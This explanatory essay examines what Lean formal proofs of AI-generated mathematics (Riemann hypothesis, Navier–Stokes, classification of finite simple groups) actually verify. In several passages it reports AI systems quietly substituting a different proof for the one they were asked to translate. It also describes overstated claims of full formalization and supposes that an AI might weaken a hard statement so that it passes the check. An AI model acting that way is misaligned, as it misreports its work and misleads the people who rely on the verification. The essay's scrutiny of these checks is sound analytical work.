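| Navier–Stokes equations | Solutions can break down under an external force | Whether they can break down without one |
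| Unit distances, May version | A deep theorem implies the counterexample | The deep theorem |
| Lech's conjecture | A corollary in the paper | The conjecture |
| Exotic four-spheres | At least one exists | Infinitely many exist |
| Finite simple groups | The whole classification, if the definitions are right | – |
| Hodge conjecture | The statement only | A proof |

### One line of Lean

The headline theorem of a Lean project is the one its makers present as the main result. In Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it is a single line with no subtraction or division, so junk values can't affect it. This statement is quick to check, but the 13 million lines behind it were much harder to compile. Buzzard recalls on Xena that his own computer quickly ran out of memory and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

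More advanced mathematics can be nearly as quick to check if Mathlib already has the concepts. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining any element with itself four times gives the identity. Alexander Grothendieck asked about 60 years ago whether the same is true of group schemes, which are roughly families of groups described by polynomial equations. In July 2026, OpenAI's model Sol found a group scheme of order 4 for which this is false, and Anthropic's Fable formalized the argument in 1,076 lines. Buzzard writes in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that compiling the file and confirming what it proved took him less than five minutes. The statement used only Mathlib's concepts, so he could trust that a "Hopf algebra" in the code was what mathematicians call a Hopf algebra.

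The Riemann hypothesis takes a little more care. It concerns the function ζ(*s*), which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and which mathematicians extend to every other complex number except 1. The hypothesis is that all its zeros have real part ½, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of 17 million lines that he had made with Claude. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the statement, which is Mathlib's own. It covers every complex number *s* and has four parts, shown here on separate lines. If the first three hold, so must the fourth:

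```
riemannZeta s = 0             -- s is a zero of ζ
¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)    -- but not a trivial one
s ≠ 1                         -- and not the number 1
s.re = 1 / 2                  -- conclusion: real part ½
```

The second line excludes the trivial zeros. Since *n* starts at 0, the expression `-2 * (n + 1)` takes the values −2, −4, −6 and so on. The real part of *s* is a real number, so the `1 / 2` at the end is the real number ½, not 0 as it would be for natural numbers.

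The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes a junk value. ζ is undefined at 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that tests the statement clause by clause, says that an early version lacked this condition and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the junk value had been 0, *s* = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been false. Because the value isn't 0, the condition is unnecessary, and the page includes a Lean proof that the two versions are equivalent.

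A reader also has to know that `riemannZeta` is the right function, but can confirm this without studying its construction. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals the familiar sum where the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, these two properties determine every value of the function except the one at 1.

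The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge stated was exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Sutherland also found that the Mathlib files the proof relied on were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed the definition of ζ.

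Alpöge's release also includes statements, not part of Mathlib, about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of ζ such as 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. One is that every zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½. Writing `≤` instead of `<` would have made this statement false, because some Dirichlet L-functions have zeros with real part 0. For example, keeping only the odd terms of ζ gives the L-function (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(*s*), whose first factor is 0 whenever *s* is a whole multiple of 2π*i*/log 2. Sutherland warns that "GRH", the generalized Riemann hypothesis, refers here only to Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians often use the name for wider classes of functions, which the Lean theorems don't cover.

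On November 25, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a much shorter version of the proof, with about 76,000 lines. Its statements have the same text, but it uses a different version of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland found differences in some lower-level definitions and had not formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. A real difference in meaning is very unlikely, given the two facts that determine ζ.

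### Targets set before the proof

Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is a *trusted statement*, a formal statement that people fix and review independently of the prover. The collection *Formal Conjectures* supplied trusted statements for three other major results of 2026.

One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, a formula built from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map undoes the map. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it. After the counterexample was announced, a formal proof confirmed it using the existing formal statement of the conjecture. The counterexample has more than two variables, so it doesn't settle the two-variable case.

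The conjecture is about the complex numbers and similar systems. In arithmetic modulo 5, the map *x* ↦ *x* − *x*⁵ has derivative 1 − 5*x*⁴ = 1, but it sends every number to 0, so it has no inverse. If the formal statement had covered such systems, this example would have disproved it, even though the example has no bearing on the conjecture itself.

The Hopf problem asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning that one can cover it with complex coordinates that fit together smoothly in the sense of complex analysis. Alpöge announced that it does, and Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, published a Lean proof of the statement in *Formal Conjectures*. The danger was that the formal statement might require only an "almost complex structure", a weaker notion that needs just a consistent way of multiplying directions by *i* at each point. Mathematicians have known for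 decades that the six-dimensional sphere has one, so a proof of that statement would only have confirmed a known theorem.

The third result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Charles Fefferman's official description of this Millennium Prize problem lists four alternatives and asks for a proof of any one:

- A: without an external force, every smooth starting flow in infinite space leads to a smooth solution for all time.
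- B: the same is true for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- C: in infinite space, some smooth starting flow and smooth external force have no smooth solution for all time.
- D: the same breakdown can happen for periodic flows.

The starting flow and the force also have to meet some technical conditions. OpenAI proved C and D. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI took the formal statement from the collection and changed only its imports, attributes, namespace and notation. The theorem therefore matches those two official alternatives, but it doesn't refute A or B, which set the force to zero. A headline such as "fluids can blow up" would mislead readers who took it to mean a fluid with no external force.

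Fefferman's text also fixes a positive viscosity ν, and a formalizer has to decide whether the breakdown must occur for every ν or just for one. The two versions are equivalent, because rescaling turns a breakdown at one viscosity into a breakdown at any other. If a flow *u*(*x*, *t*) solves the equations with viscosity 1, then ν*u*(*x*, ν*t*) solves them with viscosity ν, once the force is rescaled to match.

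*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven mathematicians who work on formalization, gives the Lean proof much of the credit for the acceptance of this result. The paper says there now seems to be little doubt that the result is correct, although it calls the written proof mostly incomprehensible. Mismatches between the lemmas in the written proof and the Lean proof don't change the main theorem.

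These statements were written before the proofs existed, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit the proofs. They could still have been wrong, since the audit of 100 easier entries in the same collection found 14 unfaithful ones. Famous problems presumably attract more careful readers than the average entry, but nobody has measured how much that helps.

### When the Lean code covers less than the paper

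On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of these (13%), the code doesn't state the main theorem of the paper. He suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete.

One of the 38 is on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Multiplicity is a number that measures how badly behaved a shape is at a point. A smooth curve has multiplicity 1 at every point, while the curve *y*² = *x*³ has multiplicity 2 at its sharp corner. The conjecture is that multiplicity can't go down under a certain kind of well-behaved map from one local ring (the algebra of a shape near a point) to another. OpenAI's paper claims to prove this without restrictions. The main theorem in the Lean file, however, is the paper's Corollary 5.4,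 which Buzzard calls "already an impressive achievement, but not the headline result."

The code isn't a misformalization if it states Corollary 5.4 correctly. But a reader who saw a Lean file next to the paper would be wrong to conclude that Lean had verified the conjecture. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed this. However, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues that the release implied that readers should accept a result whenever its statement in the article matched the one in Lean. Even by that standard, these papers need a human-checkable proof of the main theorem.

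Someone who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem. The hypothesis is an idea of Grothendieck's about describing spaces algebraically.

Buzzard's count of 38 covers only files whose headline theorem is plainly not the paper's. Finding subtler mismatches in the other 250 or so would require comparing each statement closely with the paper. Avigad and colleagues, including Buzzard, write that many of the release's pairs of informal and formal statements "diverge in subtle or significant ways." A month later, Buzzard wrote that nobody had tested the release systematically, though he had no reason to believe that the remaining tests would fail. These two remarks are hard to reconcile fully.

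### Proofs that begin with "if"

A Lean theorem can also assume part of a result instead of proving it. Erdős conjectured that among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly 1 apart grows barely faster than *n*, meaning that for every ε > 0 it stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample found by its AI. The argument relies on a theorem of number theory whose proof is more than 100 pages long.

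Within a week of Buzzard asking for a formal version, the company Logical Intelligence told him that its system had formalized the whole paper. He and his colleague Thomas Browning read the code and found that it proved only that the number-theory theorem implies that the counterexample exists. The code faithfully formalized the paper's new argument, since the paper also cites that older theorem without proving it, but Lean had not yet verified that the counterexample exists.

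There are two ways to write such an assumption, shown here in outline:

```
theorem first (h : DeepTheorem) : Counterexample := …

axiom deep : DeepTheorem
theorem second : Counterexample := …
```

In the second version, `#print axioms` lists the extra axiom `deep`. In the first, which fits Buzzard's description, it lists nothing unusual because the assumption is part of the statement, so only someone who reads the statement will notice the assumption.

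A conditional theorem also has a risk that the full theorem doesn't. Nobody has proved `DeepTheorem` in Lean, so a mistake in its formal statement could make it false without anyone noticing. The conditional theorem would then be vacuous and imply nothing about points in the plane. The risk is small if the assumption is a well-known theorem and an expert has read the Lean version carefully.

On June 26, Alexeev announced a complete formalization without that assumption. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines for it in three weeks, including proofs of hard theorems in the branch of number theory that the counterexample relies on. Removing the assumption took about half as much code as Mathlib contains, which Buzzard puts at 2.3 million lines.

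### One exotic sphere or infinitely many

In six papers dated December 4, 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space that can be continuously deformed into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere and back can also be matched with it smoothly. A counterexample is called an exotic sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, whereas the papers claim that infinitely many exotic spheres exist.

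The Lean proof also doesn't cover the papers' results on how to assemble these spheres from simple pieces, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026). The Lean theorem covers the main result, since one counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, but not everything in the papers is machine-checked. OpenAI gives two proofs of the main result. Morrison (2026) notes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that the Lean code follows only one of them, and has started a project to formalize the other.

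A mistake in the formal statement could easily make this theorem trivial. Labeling each point *x* of the real line with the coordinate *x*³ instead of *x* gives the line a second smooth structure. This structure is incompatible with the usual one because converting back requires a cube root, which has no derivative at 0. But the two lines are equivalent as smooth spaces, since the map *x* ↦ *x*³ matches them smoothly. The coordinates of the four-dimensional sphere can be distorted in a similar way, so it would be easy to prove that the sphere has two incompatible smooth structures. An exotic sphere requires that no smooth matching exists between the two structures, and a reader should look for that condition in the Lean statement.

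*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) began an independent check a day after the release, starting with whether the statement matches the standard conjecture without hidden assumptions. OpenAI's repository lists the review status as "unchecked". For the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, experts had vetted the statement before the proof appeared.

### A list of groups with 5,600 lines of definitions

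The classification of finite simple groups is a list of the building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom describes it as follows. Every finite simple group is one of these:

- a cyclic group of prime order, such as the hours on a clock with 7 hours;
- an alternating group on at least five symbols;
- a member of one of 16 infinite families "of Lie type", built from matrices and similar objects over finite number systems;
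- one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, of which the largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

The statement takes a few lines of English and about five lines of Lean, but each name on the list needs a definition, and most of the sporadic groups aren't in Mathlib. The Lean statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, in a file that imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 other files. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. He writes that he has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks "by far the strongest evidence" that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

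The proof itself rules out omissions from the list, even though Lean can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. If the code for the Monster contained a slip and described some other group, the real Monster would be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the formal statement would be false and no proof of it could exist. The same applies to a forgotten entry. For instance, some authors place the Tits group among the groups of Lie type, and others count it as a 27th sporadic group. If the formalizers had left it out of both places, the proof would have failed.

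Axiom's proof therefore rules out a list that is too short, but not one that is too long. Many groups of Lie type consist of matrices with special properties. If a definition left out those properties and allowed any group of matrices over a finite number system, it would cover every finite group, because any finite group can be represented by matrices that shuffle coordinates. The theorem would then be trivial, and the 26 sporadic definitions could be entirely wrong without affecting the proof.

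For the sporadic groups, a counting argument makes the evidence much stronger. If each of the 26 sporadic entries in the code describes a single group, and none of the other definitions accidentally covers a sporadic group, then the 26 entries must be exactly the 26 real sporadic groups. Two of the names could still be swapped, but the list of groups would be the same. This argument assumes that there are 26 different sporadic groups, which is not in serious doubt.

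So the proof best supports the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the ones Buzzard singles out as unchecked. A human reviewer with limited time would do better to check first that none of the infinite families is too broad, and then that each sporadic entry describes one specific group.

A proof of the converse, that every group on the list is simple, would also help. It would expose the overly broad definition based on matrices, since most finite groups aren't simple. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) proves simplicity for eight infinite families and 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, but not for the Monster. These proofs use Höhn's own definitions, so someone would have to show that his groups are the same as those in Tau Ceti. Even with a complete proof of the converse, someone would still have to read the code, because if one of the "families" were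 defined as all finite simple groups, both the theorem and its converse would be true but worthless.

The work that went into the proof makes such a shortcut unlikely. Axiom reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the published arguments that its team had to resolve. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the most substantial was an issue in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they got around by another route. If a faulty definition had made the classification theorem trivial, AI agents would hardly have needed to write 43.1 million lines and repair a published argument. The amount of work would be less likely to reveal a slightly loose definition that removed one difficult case.

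### Where a proof is weak evidence, and where there is none

Buzzard's argument depends on the kind of theorem. Every theorem in OpenMath, the formalization of a book on numerical methods, has a complete proof, but roughly a third of the statements seem to be unfaithful, some because they add a hypothesis that makes the theorem easier to prove. In the classification of finite simple groups, the new definitions are in the conclusion, where defining one too narrowly would make the theorem false. The hypothesis uses only "finite" and "simple", both from Mathlib. If the code had defined "simple" itself and accidentally required the groups to be commutative, the theorem would have covered only cyclic groups, and its proof would have been a student exercise.

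The Hodge conjecture is still open, so the proposed Lean version lacks even this support. Very roughly, the conjecture is that if a shape is defined by polynomial equations over the complex numbers, certain features of it, called Hodge classes, all come from smaller shapes inside it, combined with rational coefficients. The proposed statement depends on more than 10,000 lines of Lean, which have to define, among other things, the "cycle class map", which turns a smaller shape into the corresponding feature.

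An error there could make the formal conjecture false or trivially true. It would be easy to disprove if the code's map sent every shape to 0, and easy to prove if the code's definition of a Hodge class admitted only 0. A subtler error would be to put `ℤ` where `ℚ` belongs. Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch showed in the early 1960s that the conjecture fails if the coefficients have to be integers, so this change would turn a Millennium Prize problem into one with a known negative answer.

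Known cases of the conjecture can be used to test the definitions before the whole conjecture is proved. Solomon Lefschetz proved in the 1920s that the conjecture holds when the smaller shapes have one dimension fewer than the whole. A Lean proof of his theorem built on the same 10,000 lines would rule out a map that sends everything to 0. Together with proofs that some familiar Hodge classes are not 0, it would give a reader some reason to trust the definitions, though a mistake that affects only cases with a larger difference in dimension could still go undetected.

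## Does a checked Lean proof vouch for the written paper?

When a company releases a paper together with a Lean proof that passes Lean's check, the theorem is true if the formal statement is faithful. Readers tend to conclude that the argument in the paper is also right, but the check doesn't show this, because Lean checks only the proof in the code, which may use a different argument.

The second conclusion is tempting for anyone who has AI translate their own work. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, observed that mathematicians were finding AI could often convert their written proofs into Lean, and that some hobbyists and cranks had begun to use Lean to show that their proofs were correct. People who don't know Lean well will find it hard to notice when the AI has changed the argument.

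Bastounis and colleagues collected examples of such changes, two of them small enough to check by hand and two from OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations.

### Two small theorems

The first small theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave the chatbot ChatGPT-6 a wrong proof of it and asked for the same argument as Lean code that compiles. Their proof claimed that −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, when in fact it is the other way round:

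```
x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2    -- written proof: false
x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1)    -- correct factorization
```

At *x* = 0, the left side is 1, but the first right side is −1. The written proof's next claim, that both factors are nonnegative, is also wrong, because *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1. The correct factorization makes the theorem easy, because a square is never negative and *x* + 1 is nonnegative when *x* is at least −1.

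The chatbot found the correct roots and returned a valid Lean proof. A faithful translation of the written proof would have failed at the first step, showing the user that the proof was wrong.

In the second example, the written proof was correct. The theorem is that if *A* is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the diagonal entries of *A*² add up to at least 0. The written proof changes coordinates so that *A* has its eigenvalues on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal entries of *A*² are then the squared eigenvalues, so their sum is at least 0. The chatbot's Lean proof skips the change of coordinates. It writes the sum as the total of all the products *aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ* and uses the symmetry of *A* to turn each one into *aᵢⱼ*².

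For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1. The written proof adds their squares to get 9 + 1 = 10, while the Lean proof adds the squares of the entries to get 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both arguments work, but the Lean proof never uses the theorem that a symmetric matrix can be diagonalized. If the written proof had misapplied that theorem, Lean would still have accepted the Lean proof.

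### Four derivatives or five

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal model found the written proof, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify the result in Lean. The main theorem came from *Formal Conjectures*. The mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues found are in the lemmas.

One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper. The lemma concerns a smooth function *F*, with an average value of 0, on a square whose opposite edges are joined. The goal is to find a function φ whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is *F*. The paper claims that the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are enough to bound φ and its first *m* derivatives. The closest Lean theorem uses the first *m* + 5.

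The proof breaks *F* into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers (*a*, *b*). The larger the label's size *k*, the faster the wave oscillates. The proof gets φ by dividing each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)*a* + *b*. This number can be close to 0, but its size is always at least a constant divided by *k*, so the division multiplies the wave by at most about *k*. Taking *m* derivatives of φ multiplies it by at most about *k*ᵐ more. Bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* limit each wave in *F* to about 1/*k*ᵐ⁺⁴, so each wave contributes at most about 1/*k*³ to the *m*th derivatives of φ. The number of waves with labels of size around *k* is proportional to *k*, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/*k*², which is finite.

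The Lean proof applies a general lemma that leaves 1/*k*⁴ for each wave instead of 1/*k*³. This makes the sum converge faster than necessary and uses one more derivative. Other theorems in OpenAI's Lean code also require five extra derivatives.

The paper's four-derivative argument is right, as the steps above confirm. Only one step needs more explanation, the claim that (√2 − 1)*a* + *b* can't be too close to 0. Multiplying it by (−√2 − 1)*a* + *b* gives *b*² − 2*ab* − *a*², which is a whole number and is 0 only when *a* and *b* are both 0. Otherwise the product is at least 1 in size, and since the second factor is at most a constant times *k*, the first is at least a constant divided by *k*.

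Both versions of the estimate are true. The five-derivative version follows from the four-derivative one but does not imply it, so Lean has verified a weaker statement than the paper's lemma.

### A pressure bound with a different proof

The other mismatch is in the proof of Lemma 10.5, which shows that two solutions of the same Navier–Stokes problem must have the same velocity. Uniqueness matters because a breakdown in one solution would prove little if another solution did not break down. The proof compares the two solutions inside a region of size *R* and has to control the effect of the pressure near its edge.

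Let *B* measure the size of the difference between the two velocities in that region, and let *A* measure how sharply the difference varies from place to place. Apart from constant factors, the two bounds are:

```
paper:  (B + 1) * √B / R          + B^(3/4) / R^(7/4)
Lean:   (√B + 1) * (A/R + 1/R^2)  + B^(3/4) / R^(7/4)
```

The paper's bound doesn't involve *A*. Bastounis and colleagues trace the difference to how each proof handles the pressure, which at any point depends on the velocity everywhere. The paper cites a published theorem to bound the operator that describes this dependence. The Lean proof rearranges the integral so that it needs only an easier case of that theorem, which follows quickly from Fourier analysis. The rearrangement loses a derivative, which introduces *A* into the bound. Since a Lean proof has to justify everything in code, there is an obvious reason to use the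 easier theorem, though nobody has reported why GPT-6 Astra chose this route.

Either bound can be the smaller one. If *A* and *B* are both 0, the paper's bound is 0 and the Lean bound is 1/*R*². If *A* and *B* are both 0.01 and *R* is 1,000, the Lean bound is several times smaller. The Lean version also holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

Bastounis and colleagues say their two examples may not be the only ones. They also think OpenAI's Lean proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, very likely differs substantially from the written one. They base this prediction on a preliminary look and haven't worked through that proof in the same way as their two examples.

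### A loop that accepts any valid proof

Bastounis and colleagues attribute these changes to how AI systems typically produce Lean proofs. The system starts with a faithful formal statement and a written proof. It writes Lean code using the written proof as a guide, then runs Lean to check whether the code proves the statement. If the check fails, the system revises the code and tries again, stopping as soon as Lean accepts the code.

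The written proof is only a guide, and the stopping rule doesn't refer to it. If the written proof is wrong, as in the polynomial example, a faithful translation never compiles, so the loop can end only if the system departs from the text. Even if the written proof is right, the system may first find an easier valid proof, which Lean would also accept.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, measured how often AI systems depart from the text. They took written proofs of competition and textbook problems and altered one detail in each, by changing a number, replacing a symbol such as + with its opposite, or deleting the justification for a step. Seven systems translated the altered proofs into Lean, and a language model judged whether each translation kept the alteration or restored the original. The table shows how often translations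 of miniF2F proofs kept the alteration, excluding those the judge couldn't classify.

| System | Changed number | Changed symbol | Deleted justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Lean provers | 5–10% | 3–8% | 19–43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 8% | 21% |
| ProofBridge | 39% | 45% | 14% |
| ProofFlow | 33% | 27% | 29% |

ProofBridge and ProofFlow, which are built to translate proofs, did better on numbers and symbols but still restored the original more than half the time. One altered proof rewrote 4 as 5², and ProofBridge translated this as 4 = 2². The 43% in the last column is for the smallest prover, and about two thirds of its successes on deleted steps were translations that contained no proof.

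The test is a little harsh on the systems. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, and a translation that keeps "4 = 5²" can't compile unless it marks that step with `sorry`. Gui and colleagues also count it as a failure if a system supplies a justification that the text omits. But written proofs always omit some details, and supplying them is most of a formalizer's work. The rule is more reasonable because they deleted only justifications that the original proof had spelled out, but there is no sharp line between completing an argument and replacing it.

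Gui and colleagues also altered some theorem statements. All seven systems followed these changes more often than changes to the proof, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still misformalized the statement it was given by restoring the original wording in 73% to 86% of the cases the judge could classify.

### What the mismatches leave standing

Bastounis and colleagues accept that OpenAI's Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen repeated this to the press. In *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift*, Reed (2026) reports Hansen's view that the written proof and the Lean proof may well both be solutions.

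Some press coverage blurred the distinction. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* describes the Lean code as a formalization "of the argument". In its repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI promises only formalizations "of the results presented in" the papers, and even this is inaccurate if "results" includes the lemmas. Reed makes the opposite mistake, calling the change from four derivatives to five a "proof error" and concluding that mathematicians must read the Lean code line by line before trusting the result. They can trust the theorem after reading only its statement and the definitions it depends on, but before trusting the paper, they also need to read it.

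As of October 8, Reed considered it unresolved whether OpenAI would revise the Lean code or defend it. The theorem doesn't depend on that choice. OpenAI could remove the mismatch in Lemma 8.6 by proving the four-derivative estimate in Lean, or by changing the paper's estimate to five derivatives and checking that the later steps still work.

A correct Lean proof rules out one way the written proof could be wrong, which is that the theorem is false. Bastounis and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write that a correct formal proof is no evidence of whether the written one is correct. If the Lean code also contains a faithful version of each lemma in the paper, every lemma is true, and a referee can concentrate on how the paper gets from one to the next. A mistake in the written proof of a lemma could then do only limited damage. The Lean version of Lemma 8.6 is weaker than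 the paper's, so a referee has to check the written argument for that lemma.

### When the difference matters

For someone who only wants to use the theorem, it doesn't matter which argument proved it. Many results in number theory, for example, have been proved only on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true. A Lean proof of the hypothesis would remove that assumption, even if a written proof released with it turned out to have gaps.

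The difference does matter to someone who wants to use a lemma. Suppose a mathematician needs Lemma 8.6 for a wave that oscillates rapidly. The five-derivative bound is weaker by roughly a factor of the wave's frequency, which could ruin the estimate. The four-derivative bound is true, but the mathematician would have to rely on the written proof for it, not on Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues also warn that a single mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate every result built on it. That applies to the written results people think they are verifying, but the Lean theorems would still hold because their proofs use the statement as formalized.

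Their example of a library going wrong is Meta's formalization of 26 textbooks, which was criticized for unfaithful statements rather than unfaithful proofs. In its paper, Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy wrote in the Lean community's chat that he couldn't find one of these without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry folder and found that the results proved there were exactly those already in Mathlib.

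The written argument matters most to people who want to understand why the theorem is true. Mathematicians hope that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis will contain ideas they can use elsewhere, and few of them will look for those ideas in millions of lines of Lean. If they accept a wrong written proof because a different proof compiled in Lean, they will learn the wrong ideas, and future AI models trained on the mathematical literature may learn them too.

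A Lean check doesn't settle who deserves credit for a proof either. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz making this point after the Navier–Stokes announcement, during a dispute over whether OpenAI's proof had benefited from unpublished work by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models. Anyone looking for borrowed ideas would have to compare the written arguments rather than rely on the Lean proof, where GPT-6 Astra may have replaced the step in question.

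## Does searching for proofs favour flawed statements?

An unfaithful version of an open problem is often much easier than the real one. A prover that attempts many statements therefore tends to settle the flawed ones first, so they make up a larger share of its successes than of the original collection. This can happen without anyone trying to cheat, but an AI system that writes both the statement and the proof could also change the statement because the real one is too hard.

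### The selection effect

In an invented example, a prover attempts 1,000 formal statements of open problems. In 50 of them, a mistake has made the problem easy, and the prover settles 60% of those, or 30. The other 950 are faithful, and it settles 3% of those, or 28.5 on average. Flawed statements therefore make up 5% of the collection but about 51% (30 of 58.5) of the statements the prover settles.

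Bayes' rule gives the share for any numbers. Let *p* be the proportion of statements that a mistake has made easy, *e* the chance that the prover settles one of these, and *h* the chance that it settles a faithful one:

```
flawed share of successes = p·e / (p·e + (1 − p)·h)
```

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. Before the run, the odds that a given statement is flawed are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A success multiplies these odds by *e*/*h*, which is 60/3 = 20 here, so they become 20 to 19. The effect depends on how much easier the flawed statements are to prove than the faithful ones, so it is worst for the hardest problems.

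The next table, also invented, shows what happens as provers improve and as people clean up the statements.

| Flawed statements settled | Faithful statements settled | Flawed share of successes, if 5% are flawed | If 1% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5% | 81% | 45% |
| 60% | 3% | 51% | 17% |
| 80% | 20% | 17% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 2% |

A stronger prover settles more flawed statements, but they make up a smaller share of its successes because it also settles many more faithful ones. If it settled everything, that share would equal the share of flawed statements in the collection. But people give stronger provers harder problems. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on Erdős conjectures that Bloom had picked for their difficulty and interest. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. These success rates are closer to those at the top of the table than those at the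 bottom.

Inspecting the successes also reduces the number of flawed statements in the collection. If people repaired the 30 flawed statements in the first example, 20 would remain among about 970 unsettled ones, or 2%. The prover has already failed once on those 20, so they are probably harder to prove than the 30 were.

A mistake contributes to this effect only if it makes the statement easier to prove or disprove, and many don't. In the audited set of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, four are impossible to prove as written, but AlphaProof didn't disprove any of the 100 in any of its runs.

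### What reviewers have found

AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements in the *Formal Conjectures* repository. According to the project's paper, inspecting the results "primarily reveals misformalizations." The paper gives no figure, but the finding is unsurprising given the formula. If a prover can solve hardly any faithful open problems, nearly all of its successes will be on flawed statements. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof by itself on the nine Erdős statements that their larger system had resolved, it solved none.

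Statements that are easy only because of a mistake can run out. The project drew 100 open statements at random for a fixed test set, and the first runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus solved none of them. AlphaProof checks new submissions before the project accepts them, so people had presumably already repaired most of the statements that were easy by mistake.

The best count of the effect comes from a system that works in English rather than Lean. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe running an agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers, and mathematicians could definitely mark 200 of them right or wrong:

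| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a problem Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
| Correct, for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (79%) did not address the intended problem. The literature already contained solutions for eight of the other 13, which leaves five new results. The team had counted substantially more meaningful answers before its final check of the literature and of what each problem meant.

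Some of the 50 came from errors on the website or in Erdős's papers. Most came from ambiguous terms, because nobody had given Aletheia the website's definitions. For example, "convolution" can refer to two different operations. A fixed Lean statement would have specified which one, so 79% is probably too high an estimate for provers that start from a Lean statement. However, the person writing that statement could also have misread the term.

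Not every flawed problem was easy. Aletheia found a correct solution to a nontrivial version of Problem 75, and only outside experts recognized that this version wasn't the intended one. The website had accurately copied the problem from a paper in which Erdős misstated it.

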